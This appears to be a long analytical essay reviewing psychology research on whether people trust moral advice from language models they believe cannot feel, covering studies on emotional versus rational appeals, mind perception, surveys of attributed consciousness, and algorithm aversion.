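Lindauer and colleagues found that a philosophical argument raised donations by about 0.19 standard deviations and a photograph by about 0.30. The difference was not significant, and combining the two had no significant benefit. The researchers conclude that a philosophical argument can be as effective as a conventional emotional appeal.

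That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence for the argument. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only an effect in the predicted direction, and the argument's effect would have narrowly missed statistical significance under a stricter two-tailed test. The comparison between the appeals is also imprecise. Going by the standard errors, the photograph could plausibly have raised donations by anywhere from $3 less to $10 more than the argument did, so a moderate advantage for emotion remains possible.

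The argument also involved emotion. Both appeals opened with the same paragraph about children suffering from hunger, dirty water and disease, which the control group did not see. Readers of the argument reported feeling about as upset as people who saw the photograph, and both groups were more upset than the control group. Lindauer and colleagues accept that the argument may have worked partly or entirely through feeling. A defender of premise 2 can therefore accept this result and keep the premise. But if a printed argument about a drowning child engages feeling enough to count, then "bare reasons" are rare in ordinary moral discussion, and the premise rules out much less than it first appears to.

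Unemotional appeals also differ in their effects. In an earlier experiment that Lindauer and colleagues describe, adding statistics about the number of people in need to a story about one girl reduced donations. But their own argument did not noticeably weaken the photograph's effect. Statistics show how big a problem is, while Singer's argument is that people already accept a principle that covers it. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still describe the evidence on rational appeals and moral behaviour as inconclusive.

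### Personal experience and respect

Unlike an argument or a photograph, testimony has to come from someone who lived through what they describe. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies, most of which compared reactions to opponents who supported their views with facts and opponents who drew on their own lives.

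When 177 people read about someone who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns, they had more respect for opponents who cited an experience, such as losing a job to new coal regulations, than for those who cited facts they had read. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, and it was 0.54 among 425 readers of real *New York Times* opinion pieces about guns. The pattern also appeared in face-to-face conversations with 153 people in North Carolina, but an analysis of 137 television interviews found no significant overall effect on respect. In a separate survey of 251 people, more expected facts and statistics to make them respect an opposing moral opinion (56 percent) than personal experience (21 percent).

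Experiences earned the most respect when they involved harm and when the harm was close to the speaker. In a study of 408 people, opponents who had suffered harm themselves received an average respect rating of 5.08, compared with 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had suffered it and 4.21 for those who had only read about someone who had. A speaker with no personal experiences, such as a language model, is always in the last group, because it can repeat a shooting victim's story but cannot truthfully say "this happened to me". This is the best evidence from research on persuasion between people that such a speaker would be at a disadvantage in moral disagreements.

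The disadvantage of a speaker with no life experience seems to be a lack of credibility rather than a failure to arouse emotion. Kubin and colleagues found that sharing personal experiences earned opponents respect by making them seem more rational, and that people doubted an opponent's experiences less than an opponent's facts. They note that sympathy tends to make its object look less rational. Speakers can also gain credibility in other ways. In a study of 1,412 people about immigration, a scientist who cited their own research closed about 70 percent of the gap in respect between a layperson with facts and a layperson with a personal experience.

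Having no relevant experience is different from being unable to feel. A sensitive person who has never been near a gun has no personal story to tell about one. The two overlap when the experience involves suffering, since only something that can feel can truthfully say it suffered.

Moreover, a listener can come to respect a speaker without agreeing with him. Someone who favors stricter gun laws may come to respect a man who once used a gun to protect his family without changing their mind about the laws. Kubin and colleagues deliberately set persuasion aside. They cite other research in which personal stories, together with nonjudgmental listening, changed views on contentious issues, so testimony may well persuade too. But their own results cannot show how much less persuasive a speaker is without testimony.

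Kubin and colleagues also studied opponents. Facts earned as much respect as experiences among people who already agreed, and in disagreements about non-moral matters such as blenders. The laptop seller is not defending a political position against a rival, and may have no firm view. Kubin and colleagues did not test people without strong prior opinions, and they acknowledge that such people may be less sceptical of facts.

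### Conviction and reframing

In the philosophy course, views on eating meat changed a great deal and views on abortion hardly at all. Oktar and colleagues suggest that people may treat some positions as protected values, which shield their intuitions from counterarguments. The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied a closely related idea, moral conviction, which is the sense that a position reflects one's fundamental beliefs about right and wrong. If two people oppose a tax equally strongly, one because it would cost them money and the other because they think it unjust, only the second holds the view with moral conviction. People tend to experience such convictions as facts that hold for everyone, and they are less willing to defer to authorities or majorities about them.

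Conviction explains some of the resistance to argument without the contrast between reason and feeling that premise 2 relies on. Someone who regards abortion as murder, or as a basic right, will discount a clever argument for the other side much as most people would discount a proof that 1 equals 2. They may discount a moving photograph from the other side for the same reason. Convictions often come with strong emotions, but the opposing case looks suspect because the person already treats their own view as settled.

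One way around this resistance is moral reframing, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed in research on political persuasion. It means arguing for a policy from the listener's moral values, whereas people usually argue from their own. In Feinberg and Willer's experiments, conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when a message presented gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to fairness. Liberals became more receptive to military spending when the message presented the armed forces as a route out of poverty and inequality.

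A reframed message gives listeners a new reason to think that the policy serves values they already hold. It probably also engages their feelings, since patriotism is emotional. But the effect comes from matching the message to the audience, which a writer can do without sharing the audience's values or feelings. For example, a friend who knew that the laptop seller cared a great deal about family and little about rules could talk about the uncle and leave out the importance of keeping promises.

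### How much of premise 2 survives

Good evidence supports a modest version of premise 2, that a short argument seldom reverses a moral decision someone has already made and is least likely to change a moral conviction. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that moral positions change mainly through feeling. In the donation experiment, the photograph's advantage over the argument was small and uncertain. Longer teaching changed both opinions and purchases, even if reasons were not the only cause.

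The strongest version of the claim that arguments alone don't change moral positions is that reasons have no effect without feeling. This is nearly impossible to test, because almost any argument about how to treat people mentions something people care about. It is therefore also a weak basis for predicting that an emotionally detached adviser will fail to change people's minds.

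## How much feeling people see in machines

Premise 3 is that people think machines have little capacity to feel. Whether LLMs feel anything is a separate question. Psychologists studied how people judge the minds of robots well before chatbots became common. Much of their work uses the dimensions of agency and experience, which came from a single online survey.

### Where agency and experience come from

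*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) examined whether people think minds differ only in strength or in more than one way. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a frog, a family dog, a baby, an accountant, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and visitors rated which character in each of the 78 possible pairs was more capable of it. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

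Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score for each capacity, then checked which capacities rose and fell together across characters. If characters that score high for fear also score high for hunger and pain, for instance, the three capacities may reflect one underlying dimension. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such dimensions, produced two. One, which they named experience, covered 11 capacities, and hunger, fear, pain and pleasure fitted it best. The other, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

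*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports that people rated the robot Kismet very low on experience, the capacity to feel, and middling on agency, the capacity to plan and act. They also rated God much higher on agency than on experience, so people evidently do not think that a powerful mind has to have feelings.

However, Kismet is an imperfect stand-in for a chatbot. Respondents read a description, given in Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), of a "sociable" robot that responds with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling sounds. An LLM can hold a conversation but usually has no face. The survey also only compared characters with each other, so it shows that people saw less feeling in Kismet than in most of the other characters, but not whether they saw none.

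The list of agency capacities includes telling right from wrong and understanding how others feel. If people group mental capacities in this way, the seller could be certain that a chatbot feels nothing and still trust it to recognise that the uncle would be disappointed, and that disappointing him would be wrong.

### Two dimensions or three

Weisman and colleagues doubted that the survey had measured how people group mental capacities. Each respondent had thought about one capacity and many characters, so nobody had to consider how joy relates to pain or planning. The researchers instead asked each participant to rate a single character on 40 capacities. Their first two studies used a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what these can do, and those disagreements show which capacities people think go together. A later study used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

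Every study produced three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind. Body includes hunger, pain and tiredness; heart includes pride, guilt and embarrassment; and mind includes memory, sight and hearing. But when they repeated the original survey with its original method, they got the two dimensions of agency and experience again. They suggest that people may use two dimensions to compare beings with one another, and three to understand what goes on inside any one of them.

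*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three dimensions, and five under some conditions. Malle pointed out that several capacities in the 2007 survey, such as consciousness and pride, had fitted agency and experience almost equally well. With a longer list of capacities, agency split into one part covering moral capacities, deliberation and choice, and another covering perceiving, remembering and communicating.

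The number of dimensions makes little difference to premise 3, but it helps specify what people think machines lack. Participants in the studies by Weisman and colleagues readily agreed that robots can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a kind, but saw them as lacking emotions and bodily sensations.

It matters more to premise 4, which is more plausible if people associate moral competence with feeling. Weisman and colleagues give this some support, because they found that telling right from wrong grouped with guilt and pride. Malle's results support the premise less. In the first of his studies, moral capacities went with shame, but joy, anger and pain formed a separate dimension.

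### Surveys about language models

Scott et al. (2023) surveyed 100 people and found that many saw a degree of consciousness in GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier language models. Many also saw a degree of it in a robot vacuum cleaner, which suggests that people readily attribute "a degree of consciousness" to machines.

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports the best-known figure, that 67 percent of 300 people surveyed in the United States allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT could have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (certain that it was not conscious) to 100 (certain that it was). News coverage made a much stronger claim, as in Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

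Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper, that some of the 67 percent attributed only a little consciousness to ChatGPT and others thought it as conscious as a human. The average rating can be low even when 67 percent of people allow some possibility of consciousness. For example, if 33 out of 100 people answer 1, 57 answer 10, and ten answer 70, the average is only 13, and just ten people think ChatGPT is more likely than not to be conscious.

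A larger survey found a roughly similar distribution of answers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience. They defined this as the ability to perceive things and to have feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16 percent. A parallel sample of 582 AI researchers gave a median of 1 percent and a mean of 12 percent.

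Even these figures may overstate how much feeling people see in machines. The definition includes perception, so someone who thinks an AI system sees but has no emotions could reasonably give a high answer. The question was also about AI systems in general, so a respondent might think of something more impressive than a chatbot.

Some newer surveys are even harder to apply to LLMs. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) found that 68 percent of 1,000 Americans surveyed in May 2026 at least somewhat agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Someone could agree with that statement while thinking only of animals. Questions about "AI" have a similar problem. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 29 percent named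 chatbots, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites research by Ladak and Caviola which found that people attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things. In *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) compare people's beliefs with the scientific evidence. In their view, people attribute more consciousness to LLMs than the evidence supports, and less to fish and octopuses. They call attributions to LLMs high and attributions to many animals low in this sense, so both findings can be true even if people see more feeling in an octopus than in ChatGPT.

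### Machine, tool or companion

Surveys don't show how easily these beliefs change. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this in November 2024 with 470 American adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos about LLMs, which were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The machine video explained how LLMs generate text, the tool video described the tasks they are good for, and the companion video presented them as potential social companions with intentions of their own.

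Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three types.

| Type of capacity | Average after companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the emotional ratings by about half a point. Its overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating the script. Some may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on the ratings, perhaps because most people already thought of LLMs as machines or tools.

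Even after the companion video, the average rating of how much LLMs could feel was nearer to the bottom of the scale than to its midpoint. Ratings of how well LLMs could think rose by just as much, so the gap between the two stayed at 2.85 points. Colombatto and colleagues also distinguish beliefs about an LLM's experience from beliefs about its intelligence. A message that makes chatbots seem more like people may raise both without narrowing the gap between them.

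Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, using ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect. Across all groups, the average for cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 since the first study, while the average for emotional ones had barely changed, from 2.14 to 2.19. The five "emotional" capacities in the second study were having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. These had clustered with emotions in the first study's factor analysis, but none of them is a feeling in the ordinary sense. The result shows that people remained sceptical about an LLM's inner life in general. It is only indirect evidence about feelings such as joy or guilt, though it would be surprising if people's views on those had changed separately.

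In the first study, people who watched the companion video saw the most feeling in LLMs, yet they trusted LLM output less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale). The trust question was not about moral advice, but the result suggests that a machine does not necessarily become more credible as it seems more able to feel.

### What makes a reply seem conscious

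A chatbot's own words could affect people's beliefs more than a video about chatbots does. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 123 South Korean adults read 99 passages from AI responses and rated how conscious each one seemed. The researchers scored every passage on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and subjective expressiveness. They then worked out which features went with higher ratings for each individual reader.

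Displays of knowledge mattered less than emotional expression and self-reflection. Self-reflection here means comments on one's own thinking, such as Chiarella and colleagues' example, "I might be wrong." They report that references to a personal past can also make an LLM seem more conscious. So a chatbot that told the seller it might be misjudging the uncle could seem more conscious than one that wrote a well-informed paragraph about laptop prices.

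The same feature sometimes raised one reader's consciousness ratings and lowered another's, perhaps because some readers take an emotional sentence from a machine as a sign of feeling and others as a sign of a script. For 41 of the 123 readers, the eight features did not predict the ratings to a statistically significant degree. The passages also differed in many ways at once, so the study cannot show that adding an emotional phrase to a given reply would make it seem more conscious. In addition, readers rated only consciousness, and people may think a system is conscious without thinking that it can be sad or pleased.

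Chiarella and colleagues propose that people become much more willing to believe a system has experiences once it shows fluent language and apparent reflection. Ratings that Chen and colleagues collected suggest that this effect is limited. Their participants rated the cognitive abilities of LLMs fairly high but rated their emotional capacities close to the minimum.

### How large the deficit is, and for whom

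Premise 3 holds up well for the American public as a whole. Most people see very little feeling in LLMs, and much less feeling than thinking. A short video shifts the ratings only slightly. However, the direct measurements of perceived feeling date from 2024, and LLMs have improved a great deal since then.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI systems have subjective experience was 5 percent for 2024 and 30 percent for 2034. Most of the public also thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist or judge. Someone who holds that view and then gets excellent advice from a chatbot can resolve the conflict by deciding either that good advice doesn't require feeling or that the chatbot feels more than they had assumed.

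The deficit already seems smaller among people who use chatbots often. Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent users were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. Regular use may have changed their views, or people who readily see minds in machines may enjoy using chatbots more. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared four generations in a sample of 1,530 American adults. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, were consistently less inclined to see human traits in an LLM, even though youth might seem a fair proxy for familiarity.

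People who use LLMs for company or emotional support may see more feeling in them than other people do. In August 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) estimated that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with LLMs. The estimate measures behavior, and people can confide in something without believing it has feelings, as they do with a diary. But some of these users seek advice on important life issues and say they would be unhappy to lose access to their chatbots. If they do see more feeling in LLMs, averages for the general public overstate the deficit in perceived feeling among the people most likely to ask a chatbot about a moral question such as a promise to an uncle.

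## Whether people trust a moral adviser they think cannot feel

According to premise 4, people withhold moral trust from an adviser who seems unable to feel. Many people do distrust machines on moral matters, but they may do so for other reasons, such as thinking that machines reason badly about right and wrong or look only at numbers. To support the premise, we need evidence that people trust machines less because machines seem unable to feel.

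### Algorithm aversion

People distrust machines on many subjects besides morality. Myers and Everett (2025) note in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that this distrust, called algorithm aversion, occurs even when the AI performs as well as humans or better. In experiments they cite, people who saw a statistical model and a person make the same mistake lost confidence in the model sooner. People also gave the same advice more weight when it came from a human expert than when it came from a statistical model.

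A lack of feeling probably does not explain these results, because statistical prediction does not require emotions. Some of the distrust of machines on moral questions may therefore be a general distrust of machines. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing the trust machines lose on moral questions with the trust they lose on factual ones. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not make this comparison, so the aversion they found might be just as strong for decisions with no moral content.

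People can also distrust a source and still think well of its advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that 187 people, including scholars and clergy, found GPT-4's answers to dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column about as useful as the columnist's.

### Permission to decide

Bigman and Gray asked people whether it was appropriate for a machine to make a certain decision, whether the machine should be the one to make it, and whether someone should forbid the machine to make it. They combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a computer program scored 2.80 and a human driver scored 4.33.

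Their parole study also measured how much mind people saw in the decision-maker. Some of the 240 participants read about CompNet, a government supercomputer, and the others read about a committee of experts and community representatives. CompNet scored 1.80 for permissibility and the committee scored 3.42. Participants rated CompNet 1.20 out of 5 for experience and 2.73 for agency, and rated the committee 3.70 for experience and 3.88 for agency.

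People therefore saw a much larger gap in feeling than in thinking. But either gap could have made them object to CompNet, since they might have noticed that it lacked feeling and not cared. Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much each gap contributed. For feeling, the method first estimates how much less of it people see in the machine than in the committee. It then estimates how much permissibility rises with perceived feeling when the type of decision-maker and its perceived agency stay the same. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the aversion that perceived feeling seems to explain. The same calculation for agency gives a second indirect effect, and neither explains the remaining aversion.

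In the parole study, the total effect was −0.80, which is half the gap in permissibility scores because of how the researchers coded the two groups. The indirect effect was −0.39 for agency and −0.09 for experience, which leaves −0.32 unexplained. On these figures, doubts about CompNet's ability to think accounted for about half of the aversion, and its perceived lack of feeling for only about a ninth.

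However, the paper may have swapped these two figures. It gives a standard error, which measures imprecision, of 0.13 for the agency figure and 0.04 for the experience figure. A rough calculation from the sample size and the spread of the ratings suggests about 0.04 for agency and 0.12 for experience. In every other machine-human comparison in the paper, the experience figure is less precise. If the two were swapped, lack of feeling accounted for about half of the aversion to CompNet. That would make sense, because participants had read that parole decisions depend on a convict's remorse and on victims' emotional testimony.

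The other studies described a specific decision and its result. In the surgery scenario, either a medical computer called HealthComp or a Dr. Jones decides whether to operate on an injured child. The child will probably be paralysed without the operation, which has a 5 percent chance of killing him. In the drone scenario, either CompNet or a Colonel Jones orders a missile strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. People found the machine less acceptable than the human in every version, including those that ended well.

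| Decision and outcome | Did the text say the machine lacked compassion? | Indirect effect of agency | Indirect effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, no outcome given | No | −0.39 (as printed) | −0.09 (as printed) |
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| Drone strike, kills four children | Yes | −0.10 | −0.43 |
| Drone strike, good or bad outcome | Yes | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Drone strike, kills four children | No | −0.21 | −0.27 |
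| Surgery, child recovers | No | −0.33 | −0.18 (not significant) |

In three of these studies, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had a great capacity for it. This description practically gave them a reason to object. When Bigman and Gray repeated the first drone study without it, the indirect effect of experience shrank from −0.43 to −0.27 and that of agency grew from −0.10 to −0.21, and both were still significant.

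The wording barely affected how much feeling people saw in CompNet, which scored 1.16 with it and 1.08 without it. The wording may have led people to give the lack of feeling more weight. The change could also be due to chance, because the estimates are imprecise. In the surgery study without the wording, only agency had a significant indirect effect, but the operation also succeeded in that study, so either difference could explain the result.

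Myers and Everett cite this paper for the view that people distrust AI on moral decisions because it seems to lack inner experience. The results only partly support this view, since perceived agency mattered in every study and was the only significant factor in one. Mediation analysis also cannot prove that low ratings of a machine's mind caused the objections. In the surgery and drone studies, people judged permissibility before they rated the decision-maker's mind, so those who had just rejected the machine may have rated its mind lower to be consistent with that judgment.

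Bigman and Gray provide better evidence in an experiment that involved no machine. About 470 people read about Colonel Jones and the drone strike, in versions that varied his agency and his experience, or capacity to feel. Permissibility averaged 3.24 when his capacity to feel was high and 2.76 when it was low. Agency made a similar difference (3.27 against 2.71). Because the researchers varied the descriptions, this is good evidence that a perceived lack of feeling can lower a decision-maker's moral standing. But an officer who feels little is unusual and may seem callous or dangerous, whereas people expect a computer to have no feelings, so the effect could be smaller for a machine.

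### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

These studies all measured whether people would let a machine decide, not whether its advice would persuade them. Another study by Bigman and Gray came closer to the laptop seller's situation. In it, 100 people chose who should decide on the child's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after receiving a recommendation from HealthComp.

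Most people therefore wanted the machine's advice but would not let it make the decision. HealthComp presumably seemed just as unfeeling as an adviser as it did as a decision-maker, so its lack of feeling was not enough to make them reject its advice. But they may have expected it to supply survival statistics rather than a moral opinion, and the study did not measure how much weight they thought the doctor should give its recommendation.

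In another study, 240 people heard either the flat or the expressive recording of HealthComp. The expressive version, which claimed to have emotions, raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility ratings rose from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If people object to machines because they lack feeling, making a machine seem to feel more should have made it more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that it did, but that the emotional voice also unsettled people and the two effects cancelled out. When they held the mind ratings constant, people found the expressive version less acceptable than the flat one, which fits this explanation. Listeners may also have disliked hearing a computer claim emotions they did not believe it had. A rating of 1.95 is still low on a five-point scale, and a machine that people firmly believed could feel might be more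 acceptable.

The third attempt concerned expertise. When HealthComp and Dr. Jones both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of people chose the machine over the doctor. When HealthComp's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent chose the machine. But when each person judged only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no detectable difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75 percent. An expert HealthComp scored 2.63, and an average Dr. Jones scored 2.94.

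So most people will overlook a machine's lack of feeling if they can compare results and see that the machine's are better. Moral advice rarely allows such a comparison. Surgery can be judged by how many patients survive, but advice about a promise to an uncle has no agreed success rate. The seller would have to judge the chatbot's moral expertise from its advice or its reputation.

### Does more apparent feeling help?

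Young and Monroe (2019) found that people who saw more capacity for feeling in an AI also trusted its decisions in moral dilemmas more. This supports premise 4, although people who already trust AI may be more likely to see feelings in it. According to Myers and Everett, Young and Monroe used a self-driving car in a dilemma like the switch case. People trusted human decision-makers more than the AI. They also had more trust in decision-makers who sacrificed one person to save several than in those who refused.

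Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varied a character's perceived agency and experience by changing a few words of description. They analysed answers from 625 people in the United Kingdom who read about Alice, either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. In nine scenarios, Alice did something harmful or offensive, such as digging through a hidden grave or giving women smaller pay rises. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

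Zhang and colleagues then worked out how much harm and intention each contributed to perceived wrongness, with an equation of this form:

wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention + constant

When Alice was human, the weight on harm (a) was 0.204 and the weight on intention (b) was 0.372. When she was a machine, the weights were 0.334 and 0.216. People therefore gave more weight to harm and less to intention when they judged the machine.

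Higher agency made judgments of the machine more like judgments of the human. The average gap between the two equations was 0.07 for low-agency machines and 0.03 for high-agency ones, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 1. Experience had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues dropped every experience term from the final equations because none was significant in both of their statistical models, which does not show that the effect is zero. They also studied blame for a machine's actions, and people could blame a machine much as they would a person without wanting its moral advice.

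For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, mostly students aged 18 to 20, who imagined asking chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice about relationships, abortion, religion and other personal matters. Participants who saw more agency in the chatbots tended to think them more capable of moral judgment (a standardised coefficient of 0.277), as did those who found them more likeable (0.209) or more intelligent (0.198).

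Liew and colleagues left perceived experience out of their survey because people attribute so little of it to chatbots. If nearly everyone gives chatbots the lowest rating for feeling, that rating cannot explain why some people think chatbots are more moral than others do. But the belief that chatbots cannot feel could still lower everyone's opinion of them, and a survey that doesn't ask about feeling cannot detect this. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that seeing agency in a chatbot makes people think it is moral, because thinking it is moral could instead make them see agency in it.

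Perceived feeling may matter more when little is at stake. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people compared a warm chatbot with a competent-sounding one. In less serious moral situations, they thought the warm chatbot was more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions. In serious situations, they thought the competent-sounding chatbot was more capable of emotion. The laptop seller's problem is closer to the less serious cases, so this result favours premise 4, although a warm tone can also win trust simply by being pleasant.

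### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

People may distrust machine advisers because they expect to dislike the advice. Myers and Everett tested reactions to utilitarian advice in four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants read sacrificial dilemmas and saw advice for or against the sacrifice from human or AI advisers. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers must smother a crying baby or be found. The utilitarian adviser appealed to the greater good, while the other appealed to a duty not to kill.

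Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. They trusted both advisers less when they recommended smothering a baby or otherwise using someone's death as a means to save others. When the death was only a side effect of saving others, participants trusted the utilitarian adviser more, but largely because they agreed with the advice. After Myers and Everett accounted for this agreement, participants trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in both kinds of dilemma.

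A second study, of 1,030 people, included choices closer to ordinary life. In one, a woman had planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother was lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants trusted an adviser who told her to stay with her mother more than a utilitarian adviser who told her to build the houses because that would help more people, mostly because they disagreed with the utilitarian advice. In the dilemmas about killing, utilitarian advisers lost trust even after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, and human advisers lost more trust than the AI did.

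One explanation for the smaller loss is that people expect machines to be utilitarian. Participants were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In the last study, 377 people saw the judgments of four unidentified advisers across three versions of a dilemma, and then learned that at least one adviser was an AI. The adviser who always recommended the sacrifice was picked as most likely to be an AI by 48.5 percent of participants. Participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected it. Everett said in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends partly on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses.

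This explanation differs from the one in premise 4, though the two may be connected. People might expect a machine to sacrifice one person for five because they think it cannot feel horror at the killing. Patients with ventromedial damage, whose social emotions are blunted, approve of such sacrifices more often than other people do. Myers and Everett did not ask participants how much they thought the advisers could feel, so their results cannot show whether this is why people expect machines to be utilitarian.

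The expectation doesn't explain all of the distrust either, because participants also lost trust in the AI when it argued against killing. They seemed to treat good advice from it as a fluke. Agreeing with a human adviser made them expect to agree with that adviser again, but agreeing with the AI had a much smaller effect. The laptop seller might therefore welcome a chatbot's advice about the uncle but trust it little more on the next question.

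### Trusting an adviser and following it

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, and it does not determine whether a person follows the advice. The laptop seller might distrust chatbots on moral matters and still keep the promise after one points out that the uncle is counting on it. The seller might also trust the chatbot completely and take the extra $100 anyway.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, some participants agreed with a robot adviser without trusting it. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Others thought its suggestion was probably well informed but did not fully trust its moral reasoning. Participants who went along with the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. The participants' comments were mostly about the robot's understanding and its focus on the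 end result, and less about whether it could feel.

In their first two studies, Myers and Everett asked participants for their own view of each dilemma before showing them the advice, but not afterwards. In the later studies, they asked only afterwards. So although the studies show that people trust AI advisers less, they do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

Colombatto and colleagues measured both what people said about trust and whether they followed advice. Their 410 participants each compared 40 pairs of countries by population. The advice attributed to ChatGPT came from earlier participants and was right about 62 percent of the time, no more often than the 410 participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time.

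People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who thought it had more capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often, once the analysis accounted for perceived intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a machine with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and so less reliable on facts. Users of companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious than other people did, but tended to take less of its advice.

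The more conscious people thought ChatGPT was, the more they said they trusted its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not switch to its answers more often (−0.10). People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the countries task did switch more often (0.58), so stated trust is still informative. But something that raises stated trust may not increase influence, so studies that only ask people whether they trust a moral adviser could overstate how much perceived feeling matters.

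The countries task cannot show whether perceived feeling helps a moral adviser, because population questions have correct answers and a capacity for guilt or happiness does not help anyone find them. The results are evidence against the idea that people follow any machine more readily when they think it can feel. If perceived feeling gives an adviser more influence, it probably does so only on certain subjects. Colombatto and colleagues think it may matter more than intelligence when people want advice about relationships or mental health. The laptop seller's question is partly about a relationship with an uncle.

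## Whether detachment is a defect or an advantage in a moral adviser

People who trust an adviser less because it seems unable to feel may be right to do so, or feeling may be irrelevant to the quality of its advice. Philosophers disagree about this. Some think an adviser without feelings lacks part of what moral judgment requires, while others have described the ideal moral judge as free of emotion. Psychologists have a parallel dispute about influence, because the detachment that makes people trust a machine less might also make it seem impartial.

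### Sentimentalism and the well-informed psychopath

Sentimentalists such as Hume and Prinz hold that moral judgments consist of feelings or depend on them. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, describes several ways judgment and feeling might be connected. These possible connections have different consequences for an adviser that feels nothing.

Non-cognitivists think a moral judgment is a desire-like state, such as disapproval, which cannot be true or false. If they are right, an unfeeling adviser could say that breaking the promise would be wrong but could not make the judgment that those words normally express. Hybrid theorists think a moral judgment combines a belief with a feeling, so on their view the adviser could have at most the belief. On a third view, which Fletcher calls realist-sentimentalism, to judge that the seller would be acting wrongly is to believe that a certain feeling,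 such as resentment towards the seller, would be fitting. Someone incapable of resentment could still believe this and be correct.

A hypothetical psychopath feels no guilt or sympathy but has learned every moral rule and always gives correct advice. He tells the laptop seller to keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it. The seller wanted to know what to do, and the answer is correct even if the psychopath is only reporting what people with feelings would judge, as a strict sentimentalist would say.

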